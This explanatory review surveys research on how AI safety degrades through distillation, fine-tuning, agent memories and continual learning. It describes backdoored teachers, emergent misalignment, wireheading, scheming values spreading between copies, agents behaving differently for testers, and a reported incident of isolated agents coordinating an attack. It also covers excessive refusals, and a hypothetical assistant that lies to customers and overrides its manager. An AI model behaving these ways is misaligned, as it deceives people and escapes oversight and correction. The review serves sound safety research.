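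Some of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have continued differently. These were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those tokens out of training cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6.

Traits can also pass through on-policy distillation, where the student trains on text it wrote itself, so an inspector reading the training text would see only the student's writing. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment passed more strongly this way than through fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

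### Inheriting good conduct

The same process can make a student safer. In Tang and Yen's experiment, the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm only 5.7 points more often than the unmodified teacher, yet its Qwen student gained 13.1 points and its Granite student 6.9. The harm-accepting teacher had larger effects on both students, but it had also moved 25.7 points from the unmodified teacher, so these results don't suggest that bad conduct passes more easily than good. One drawback of the extra caution was that students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing to act when only property was at risk.

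Askin and colleagues report that distillation from an aligned teacher restores a misaligned student's alignment. Dang and colleagues' teacher that preferred reversible actions also passed that preference to its students. On tasks where deletion was the correct action, the students chose a reversible action instead 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. This may be ordinary imitation, since the filter left reversible actions in the training data.

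This gives developers a reason to make a model safe before it teaches others. Fixing the student afterwards is less reliable. Tang and Yen gave some students further training on pairs of better and worse answers. This narrowed the gap between students of harm-accepting teachers and students of unmodified ones from 16.6 points to 7.0 for Granite, but only from 14.5 to 12.8 for Qwen. Fine-tuning on examples of safe answers made every student they tried it on less likely to avoid harm.

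### Checking the teacher as well as the data

Several defences work in one setting and fail in another. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers in a list destroys the signal, as does paraphrasing. But when Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the teachers' science answers, the difference between the students remained. Penalising a student for moving away from its original outputs early in training had worked in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit network it only reduced accuracy from 55% to 49%. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method for finding a hidden trait without knowing what it is. It was tested only on a single model with small adapters, and it relies on the teacher showing the trait consistently across tasks, which a teacher with a backdoor doesn't do.

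Dang and colleagues conclude that developers should test both teacher and student in ambiguous situations, and should treat a model's distillation history as part of the case for its safety. A useful record would list every teacher, including its checkpoint, its instructions and its own teachers. Where no record exists, watermarks could help identify teachers, but only those whose developers had marked their output. Tang and Yen cite research showing that a watermark in training text can leave detectable traces in the student, although paraphrasing the text can weaken them.

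Knowing the teacher doesn't help much if it behaves well whenever somebody tests it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses subliminal learning to investigate such a model. The researchers distil a suspect model into a student and ask the student about its own behaviour. One teacher had a hidden habit of becoming much more cheerful as a conversation went on. Its student described the habit in detail, although it had trained only on single exchanges, which can't show a change over a conversation. The student's reports of some habits became common early in training and then rarer, perhaps because it learned about a habit before it learned to conceal it.

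Self-distillation, in which an assistant teaches itself, is a particularly hard case. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and only the teacher's context differs, as with Cloud and colleagues' owl-loving teacher. If the office assistant trains overnight on answers it gave with Monday's correction in context, anything else in that context could also influence the answers, including an email in which a supplier told it to approve payments without checking. A record of the assistant's teachers would need to include what each one had in its context, which means keeping a great deal of text for a system that updates every night.

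## How later learning weakens safety training

A model can forget its safety training as it can forget any other skill, because the same weights hold both. Later training on harmless material makes many models more willing to carry out harmful requests, and training on bad examples can make some of them behave badly in general. The notes a system saves and the tools it makes for itself can also make it less safe, even when its weights don't change. Several remedies preserve most of the safety training, but researchers have tested them mainly on small models and over a few updates.

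### Why harmless training does damage

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intended it to. Llama-2 models gave harmful answers more often after training on an ordinary set of instructions, as Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. Qi's team later argued that safety training is shallow, mostly changing the first few tokens of a reply. The rest of a reply usually matches its opening, so a model that starts with "Here is the letter" instead of "I can't help with that" usually goes on to comply.

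Suppose a developer fine-tunes the office assistant on 5,000 invoices and letters, and in every example the assistant does what the manager asked. This training makes the assistant more likely to start a task immediately, and it can make refusals rarer even though none of the examples was harmful.

The order of training also matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites earlier research in which safety fell further when a model learned a task after its safety training than when it learned the task first. A developer can put safety training last before release, but anything the system learns after release will still come after that training.

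Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested how several updates affected two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained adapters for each model on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six possible orders, then gave each model 240 harmful requests. On average, the share that Mistral carried out rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama's rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. Both models ended up less safe than they started in every order.

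The damage from a task depended heavily on what the model had already learned. Llama's figure rose to only 10.4% when it learned science questions first, but averaged 47.7% in the versions that learned them last. Testing an update on the original model is therefore a poor guide to what the same update will do six months later, when the model has learned other tasks.

Llama originally refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that merely look harmful, but after the three tasks it refused only 12.3%. It had become more willing to comply with almost any request, which made it more useful but also more dangerous.

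### Replaying safety examples

In the same study, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested which kind of replay best protects safety. They added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of the safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful reply. They trained some models on the supplied replies, some to match the scores that the original model gave to each possible token (a form of distillation), and some on both.

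The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model carried out and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it refused, averaged over three of the orders. Lower is better in every column.

| Protection | Mistral, harmful obeyed | Mistral, harmless refused | Llama, harmful obeyed | Llama, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new task | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
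| None | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supplied replies | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matching the original | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Training on the supplied replies almost eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. An office assistant with this problem might refuse to write a letter about killing off a project. Matching the original model had few side effects, but it preserved the original's faults, including Mistral's compliance with about half of the harmful requests. Matching would therefore suit a model whose safety training was already good, and the supplied replies would suit one whose safety training needed improving.

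Neither kind of replay impaired learning of the new skills. Mistral scored between 53 and 54 out of 100 for writing code with or without replay, so a developer who looked only at task scores would have missed both the harmful compliance and the excessive refusals. Replay added about 10% more training steps. When the share of harmless requests in the safety examples was raised from 30% to 50%, Mistral's refusal rate for harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 points in two of the orders, and harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points.

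The researchers also examined the direction of activity inside the models that earlier work had linked to refusal. In Mistral, training to match the original left this direction almost unchanged (a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical), while training on supplied replies changed it considerably (0.72). Yet the version trained to match the original was by far the less safe of the two, so checking that this direction was still in place would have been falsely reassuring.

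### Keeping updates away from safety

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, tracked how safety eroded over five updates and tried to keep each one from changing the weights that safety depends on. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples each of medicine, law and code, then extended the series to finance and science. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias, each scored out of 100.

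| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapters | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor starts by using 500 examples to estimate which directions in the adapter's weights matter most to safe replies. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect. During training, it removes the part of each update that lies along them:

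new step = g − VVᵀg

Here g is the step that the new task calls for, and the columns of V are the protected directions.

In the two-weight example, suppose task A is safe behaviour and task B is a new skill. Only w₁ affects A, so the protected direction is (1, 0). B's usual step is (−1, −1). Removing the part along the protected direction leaves (0, −1), so training changes only w₂ and ends at (1, −1), where the model gets both tasks right. Elastic weight consolidation failed on this example when the model learned B first, but protecting directions works in either order. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the model trained with elastic weight consolidation had a safety score of only 52.1 after three updates.

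In real networks, the important directions shift as the model learns, so Guo and colleagues recalculate them after every domain. They also test the model on 200 harmful requests, and retrain it briefly on safety examples if its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%. After three domains, the model's average score on the new skills was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for plain adapters, and its general knowledge was slightly better. Each training step took about 18% longer, and the extra calculation and testing added about 17 minutes per domain.

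Even so, the safety score fell by about two points with each domain. At that rate, twenty more such updates would lower it by another 40 points. An overnight update based on a few corrections would be far smaller than these, so this rate is a poor guide to how fast a real assistant's safety would decline, but small losses can still add up over many updates. Guo and colleagues also warn that a long series of updates could eventually use up the directions that safety doesn't depend on, though they saw no sign of this after five domains.

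Scores are hard to compare between studies. Guo and colleagues give Mistral-7B-Instruct a starting score of 88.7, which averages its results for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and bias. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that their version carried out 52.1% of harmful requests. With a refusal rate of about 48%, the average couldn't exceed 83 even if the model scored perfectly on truthfulness and bias. The model versions, requests or automatic judges must have differed, so the changes within each study are more informative than the absolute scores.

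### Making the original model harder to damage

Replay and SafeAnchor only help if whoever does the later training uses them, so they don't protect a model that a customer fine-tunes in the ordinary way. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead changed the original safety training so that ordinary fine-tuning would do less harm.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of a model's answers. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), maximises

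−λ log(average of exp(−r / λ))

where r is the reward for an answer and λ controls how heavily bad answers count. Suppose one model earns 0.8 for every answer, while another earns 1 for 80% of its answers and 0 for the rest. Both average 0.8, so standard training treats them as equally good. With λ = 0.2, the consistent model still scores 0.8 but the erratic one scores only 0.32.

The formula comes from asking how low the average reward could fall if later training moved the model by a limited amount, measured by KL divergence. A small update can easily make a bad answer common if the model already gives it occasionally, but less easily if the model almost never gives it.

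Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion weights on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or standard reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on general instructions or school mathematics. After this fine-tuning, the FRPO models still refused harmful requests more often than the standard ones, and for Mistral this safety advantage held across a wide range of training settings. After the mathematics training, the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% on mathematics and the standard version 55.5%, with almost identical scores for general knowledge, so the safety advantage didn't simply come from learning less.

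The clearest figures come from a test unrelated to safety. Two copies of a mathematics model both scored 73.0% on mathematics before training on code. Afterwards, the standard copy scored 42.3% on mathematics and the FRPO copy scored 64.5%, while both scored about 62% on coding. This suggests that FRPO protects earlier learning in general.

FRPO needs no extra computing, but it has drawbacks. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the models more helpful, the versions that kept more of their safety ended up slightly less helpful. The protection also covers only a limited amount of drift. In these tests, models that drifted beyond the limit had usually become useless anyway, but a system that learned well for years might move much further from its starting point and stay capable. FRPO is therefore better suited to limited updates. Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested it against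 only one later round of training.

### When bad examples have broad effects

A model that has forgotten its safety training refuses less often. Some training can also make a model behave maliciously in areas the training didn't cover. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

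In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice produced a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers.

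Forgotten refusals can't explain this misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before training on the bad advice, it gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions, all in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was about as broadly misaligned as the version with safety training.

Their explanation is that the model already contains many characters, learned from its pretraining text, and that bad examples lead it to act as a villainous one. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found a feature, a recurring pattern of activity, which they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona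 Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. By strengthening single features, they produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models that had been behaving well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) further supports this explanation by identifying the relevant pattern before any training on bad examples.

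If the model has only switched characters, it should be easy to switch back. This was true of a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code, since training it on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. Someone would still have to notice the misalignment before applying this fix.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion weights. The models had mostly learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the improvement. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that made models behave clearly better for the same fit to the training data. Early stopping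 may therefore work because the model learns slightly less from the bad examples.

Better pretraining data doesn't seem to help. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models pretrained on very different material about AI all became misaligned after training on each of three bad datasets. Some of the disagreement about how often misalignment occurs probably comes from the tests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the measured rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

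For a system that learns from its users, the most relevant question is whether ordinary data can cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that flawed answers written by people did so only if training had also left the model slightly incoherent, or if it was already slightly misaligned. A few careless habits in an office's files are therefore less worrying than 6,000 deliberately bad examples. Training with rewards may be riskier. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) write in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during its own reinforcement learning became misaligned in other situations. When Wang and colleagues tested cheating on real coding tasks, the model did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

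### Drift while the weights stay frozen

An agent can become less safe without further training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, fix software bugs for three rounds and save a summary of the strategies that worked. With that summary in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before. Some of its attempts to comply failed, but it produced harmful code in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%.

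An agent can also learn the wrong aim from its memories. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was one run with ten test questions, so it shows how such a decline can happen but not how often.

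Agents can also act unsafely when they reuse tools they wrote themselves. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents wrote a tool for a harmless job and were then given a similar job that carried a security risk. Across eight models, they handled the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where age and postcode can also identify people. Agents were even worse at judging tools from the internet. The best of six models rejected only 7.3% of software projects with hidden malicious code. An instruction to check for danger raised this to 69.0%.

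*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of the memories caused the drop in refusals, since long contexts can harm performance by themselves. Seven models were given memories of harmless web tasks and then asked to do harmful things in a browser. GPT-4o's rate of harmful compliance rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 22%. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the memories, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase.

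The memories described how to complete tasks but not when to stop, and the agent became less safe as it retrieved more of them. Some of the apparent decline in safety was an increase in competence. In tests with household tasks, 39% of the cases in which Claude went from safe to unsafe arose mainly because a memory had helped it format its answer correctly, whereas its earlier failures had made it look safe.

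Every note in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was harmless when read alone, so a manager who checked the office assistant's file line by line would find nothing to delete. This kind of drift can therefore be hard to correct, even though readable notes ought to make it easier to correct than a change to the weights. Adding memories of past refusals kept harmful compliance down, but the agents then completed fewer ordinary tasks, much as Mistral did after training on supplied refusals. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as reference material only, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents which change their own memory, skills, workflow or weights can lose ordinary abilities too.

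### From small models to leading ones

The experiments on repeated updates used models with 7 to 9 billion weights and at most five rounds of training. Leading models are far larger and have had more thorough safety training. Evidence on the effect of size is mixed. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, and the larger ones kept more of their safety. But Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models reverted more readily to their behavior before safety training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, larger models also developed more severe emergent misalignment.

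The results on GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are better evidence that these failures aren't confined to small models, although all three models are more than a year old. The memory tests are also closer to real use, because they involved adding notes to finished products much as customers do.

The rates of decline are the figures least likely to apply to leading companies' models. A leading company would mix safety examples into its updates and test each checkpoint, whereas the worst results here come from models that had no protection. Those results better indicate what could happen when a business fine-tunes an open model on its own files, one department after another, and checks only whether the model has learned the new job.

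## How a learning system's goals could change after release

An agent that refuses fewer harmful requests may still be trying to do what its developer intended. A change in its goals would be deeper. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues about agents built on language models, argues that an agent's goals could change in three ways. The agent could learn from rewards that its developer didn't choose, reorganise its values by reflecting on them, or pick up values from other copies of itself. Researchers have seen some of the early steps, but the case for the later ones still rests mostly on argument.

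A goal here means more than a habit. An AI office assistant that sends too many payment reminders has a habit. If it finds another way to press customers for money whenever somebody blocks the last one, it has something closer to a goal. A goal is harder to test for than a known habit because it can produce behaviour that nobody has seen before.

### Rewards from the job

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, the system learns from whatever work customers assign. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the sequence, treats this as an extra stage of training with its own objective, which is to do that work well. People change in similar ways at work. Someone who has to bill a certain number of hours can become less honest about how they spend them, and a salesperson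 may get better at manipulating people.

An agent's goals would change this way only if its job rewarded behavior the developer didn't want, the updates reinforced that behavior, and the agent carried it over to other situations.

Suppose a company judges its AI office assistant by how many overdue invoices customers pay within 30 days. A polite reminder gets 60% of them paid, while one that falsely claims legal action has begun gets 75%. At first, the assistant makes the false claim in 2% of its letters. Each round of training teaches it to make the claim as often as it appeared in the previous round's successful letters, so the odds of a false claim grow by a factor of 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25 per round. Although nobody asked the assistant to lie, the claim appears in about 16% of letters after ten rounds and 64% after 20.

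The assistant might have learned only to mention legal action in reminders, or it might have learned more broadly to say whatever gets a result. Only the broader lesson would be a change of goals, and it could lead the assistant to start misleading its own manager.

Good evidence supports the narrow kind of learning. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent learned to grant unreasonable refunds because they earned high ratings. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also cites Wang et al. (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Their experiment shows how easily someone can set up a job with a bad incentive, but not that the agent became dishonest in other tasks.

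The least certain step in this argument is whether such lessons would spread to unrelated behaviour. Research on emergent misalignment shows that they can, but mostly after training on many bad examples. Most of an office assistant's work would be harmless. Long jobs may add to the risk. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* credits Marius Hobbhahn and Alexander Meinke with the concern that tasks lasting weeks could push agents towards choosing actions purely by their expected results.

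An agent could also tamper with the reward itself, which researchers call wireheading. The office assistant, for example, might mark unpaid invoices as paid. A commenter on the post found it odd that the discussion left this out, since current models already exploit flaws in their rewards in other ways. The authors agreed that they should have mentioned it but considered it less central, because a model could also take over its reward during ordinary training, and an agent that keeps learning doesn't necessarily have access to the mechanism that rewards it. They accepted that continual learning makes it more likely that the agent has such access, or learns enough about the mechanism to gain control of it. Losing control of the reward would be worse than choosing it badly, because the company could no longer correct the agent by changing what it rewards.

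### Reflection on values

An agent's values could also change because it thought about them. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's main example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they conflict. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for a highly capable AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give it a reason to take over.

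Systematising values can have good or bad results. It has led some people to care about the suffering of animals. But someone who cared only about eliminating suffering could conclude that it would be right to kill everyone who might suffer. An agent could also end up with a system based on duties or virtues, or with no values at all.

The argument starts from the usefulness of reflection. An agent on a long job has to ask whether its methods are working, and sometimes whether a subgoal is worth pursuing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that even an agent built purely for capability would therefore be able to question goals, and lists four things that might lead it to question its most basic ones:

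- Its goals conflict. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where it can't be all three, and it might respond by ranking one of them above the others.
- Its developer encourages it. Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, expresses the hope that Claude will reflect on its core values and genuinely endorse them.
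- It meets an unfamiliar situation in which people's preferences are unclear, so it has to work out what they would want.
- Its understanding of the world changes. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity consists of nothing beyond psychological continuity. Parfit then argued that it is incoherent to care greatly about your own future welfare and not at all about other people's. A model that valued conscious welfare might similarly have to rethink its values if it decided that consciousness didn't exist.

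An agent that keeps learning can save any such conclusion, in its notes or its weights, and start from it next time.

Suppose the manager has told the office assistant to follow instructions and to be honest with suppliers. Hartley asks whether its payment will be late, and the manager wants the assistant to avoid the question. The assistant decides that both rules exist to protect people who depend on the company, and writes itself a note to put those people first when rules conflict. A month later, it pays Hartley early, against the manager's instructions, because Hartley is short of cash. The assistant has stopped treating the manager's instructions as binding, though its note might look admirable to a reader.

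Most of the evidence for this kind of change comes from people. Shao and colleagues' agent did reach a general conclusion, but about how to earn high ratings rather than which aims were worth having.

The most doubtful part of this argument is that an agent would go from questioning its methods to questioning its basic aims. Subramani and colleagues call it "less obvious" that reflection would reach an agent's highest motivations. An agent could think hard about how to collect invoices without asking whether it should, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. An agent also doesn't have to reconcile conflicting values. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that people often just act on whichever value feels stronger at the time.

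An agent could also adopt a principle without acting on it. Another commenter suspected that many people who call themselves strict utilitarians have a verbal commitment that conflicts with their other motives. A language model's written principles may have just as little influence on its behavior, since agents in the memory tests often failed to apply notes they had retrieved.

### Values that spread between copies

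A change in one assistant's values would do limited damage if that assistant worked alone, but copies that share a memory or weight updates could pass the change on. Researchers call this memetic spread, after the original sense of "meme", an idea that spreads as people copy it. Coding agents already share something like a memory on a small scale when several copies of Claude Code work on one task and read the same instruction file.

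In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that an AI that is aligned at first, or that only occasionally schemes (secretly works towards goals its developers would oppose), could become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. Values that make an agent want long-term influence are especially likely to spread because, unlike most values, they give it a reason to pass them on to later copies. Mallen argues that most such values are dangerous.

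A note could also spread without any agent intending it. Suppose the assistants tidy a shared notes file every week. Each time, an ordinary note has a 90% chance of being kept, and a note marked "never delete" has a 99% chance. After a year, the ordinary note has a 0.4% chance of remaining (0.9⁵²), and the marked note has a 59% chance (0.99⁵²). The marked note could last even if it didn't help the assistants with their work.

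Some personas have already spread between chatbots with people's help. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez, describes "spiral personas" that persuaded users to call them up in many chats, share prompts for doing the same, and post descriptions of them online. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the models in known cases of this kind were playing characters that valued their own survival or replication, as Mallen's argument would predict. But users may also have spread these personas because they liked them, so the cases don't show how well such values would spread between agents doing tasks.

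An incident in July 2026 showed how quickly agents can influence each other when they can communicate. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an independent investigation, later discussed the agents' motives with Patel. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them. The incident is strong evidence that a plan can spread between agents, but not that the message board gave them new values that would have outlasted the evaluation.

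A commenter on Mallen's post doubted that dangerous values would emerge this way, because training also selects for some values over others, probably more strongly than a shared notes file does. If training hasn't produced a desire for power, the milder selection after release probably won't either. The commenter accepted that this argument is weaker if a developer works hard to prevent scheming in training and does nothing about it afterwards. The argument also depends on the two settings favouring similar values. Another commenter suggested that a small number of AIs might mostly repeat human ideas and appear perfectly aligned, but that quite different ideas could spread once there were many AIs reading mostly each other's output.

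### How the changes could combine

The three kinds of change could also follow one another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an agent that picks up a bad goal from its work and at first pursues it only in certain situations. By reflecting on the goal, the agent turns it into a consistent aim that lasts across tasks, and then passes it to other copies. The office assistant might learn to make false threats, conclude that its real purpose is to get the company paid, and write this in a file that every other office's assistant reads.

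All of this together is much less likely than any one part, but with many copies it has many chances to happen. Suppose 1% of assistants learn a bad lesson that carries over to other work, and a tenth of those turn it into a lasting aim. Each assistant then has a 0.1% chance of doing both, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent assistants does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. If any do, and the assistants share nothing, probably only one or two are affected. If they share a memory, one might be enough to affect them all. Real copies aren't independent, because they start with the same weights and often do similar work. The chance that none of them changes is therefore probably higher than the 37% this calculation implies, but the chance that many change at once is probably higher too.

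### What might keep goals stable

Developers give models a consistent personality and set of values through character training. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that it will improve until even a lot of further training can't easily override the character it produces. If a model's good motives are deep enough, reflection might refine them without replacing them. There is little evidence for this so far, and harmless fine-tuning easily weakens refusals in small models, which is a reason for caution. However, refusing certain requests is a much narrower trait than a whole character, so character could prove robust even if refusals are fragile.

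Further learning might also correct some of the errors that earlier learning introduced. People often pursue a subgoal, notice that it has taken them away from what they care about, and change course. An agent could do the same, especially if it saved reminders of its original values. This would work only if those values were still strong enough to make the agent notice the problem. Self-correction is least reassuring for an agent that keeps learning indefinitely in areas its developer never considered.

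Text offers more practical protection. If an agent can keep its conclusions only as written notes, people can look for notes that suggest new goals and delete them. But the notes that made agents less safe in Zhao and colleagues' experiment all looked harmless when read alone, and a busy agent could write far more than anyone would check. Text is also easy to copy. *Personality Self-Replication*, by the writer Egg Syntax, describes a possible threat in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents with them. An agent whose learning was all in its weights would have to steal the weights to do this. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* still considers opaque shared memories the greater danger. That seems right, because people can at least search for copied files.

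These protections may be weakest where agents learn most freely. Subramani and colleagues think AI companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with opaque and unbounded updates, especially if safer ones can do most office jobs. But they expect open-source developers to release such agents once the technology is widespread, which could pressure companies to do the same if those agents were much more capable. Companies might also use them internally for the hardest problems, such as cancer research, and sell only tested snapshots. Dario Amodei, who doubts that continual learning is necessary, suggested in February 2026 that preventing AI systems from learning continually might be one way to make them safe.

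### What researchers expect

Subramani and colleagues also surveyed a few AI safety researchers, using an earlier draft of their argument. They published results from nine people, including Mallen, and describe the survey as fairly low-effort. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varied. They defined transformative AI as AI that could do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs worldwide, or that earn more than half of all wages.

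| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will language model agents that keep learning reflect on their goals? | 8 of 9 expected this |
| Will reflection cause significant goal drift in early transformative agents that keep learning? | 3 of 7 expected this |
| Will agents that keep learning be widespread within three years? | 5 of 7 gave it less than 50%, including 3 who gave it less than 30% |
| Will the first transformative AI systems keep learning in this way? | 4 of 6 gave it more than 50%, including 3 who gave it more than 70% |

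Most respondents expected reflection, but fewer than half of those who answered expected it to change an early transformative agent's goals much. This fits the view that the doubtful step is from reflection to new goals. But so few people answered that one or two different respondents could have reversed the result on goal drift. Respondents also disagreed widely about timing, with the highest and lowest probabilities 70 percentage points apart on each of the survey's three forecasting questions. Some of the disagreement was about definitions. One respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread use within three years, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes that weren't widely used because of cost, reliability or security.

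Other people's forecasts vary just as much. In June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate, because he expected AI to speed up its own development. Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to fix the main weaknesses of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that skill files and context would be good enough within the year. If Mowshowitz is right, new goals would appear mainly in text, where people are more likely to notice them.

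In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading model's weights change daily by early 2027. By the end of that year, a misaligned successor learns well enough to pursue ambitious long-term goals. Its many copies cooperate closely, and people speak of them as a single collective. The scenario describes what could happen and is not evidence that it will.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects danger sooner and doesn't think it depends on learning after release. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than 1%. He expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, but argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be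 beyond human control. He thinks fixing flawed rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If he is right, a model could have dangerous goals before its release, and freezing its weights at release would preserve them.

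## Testing and monitoring a system that keeps changing

Freezing a model's weights at release means the public uses the same model the testers examined, though it can't remove a dangerous goal. If the model keeps learning, the test results describe a system that fewer and fewer people are using. Retesting every copy after every change would cost far too much, so developers would have to test a sample, predict how copies will change, or restrict the changes.

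### What a release test covers

A release test examines one checkpoint. With a frozen model, the results hold until the next version comes out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. The results could go out of date in several ways:

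- The assistant works with security researchers and learns more about breaking into computers than it knew when the testers measured this.
- Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason, so the assistant learns to refuse less.
- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and becomes more careful with testers than with other people.

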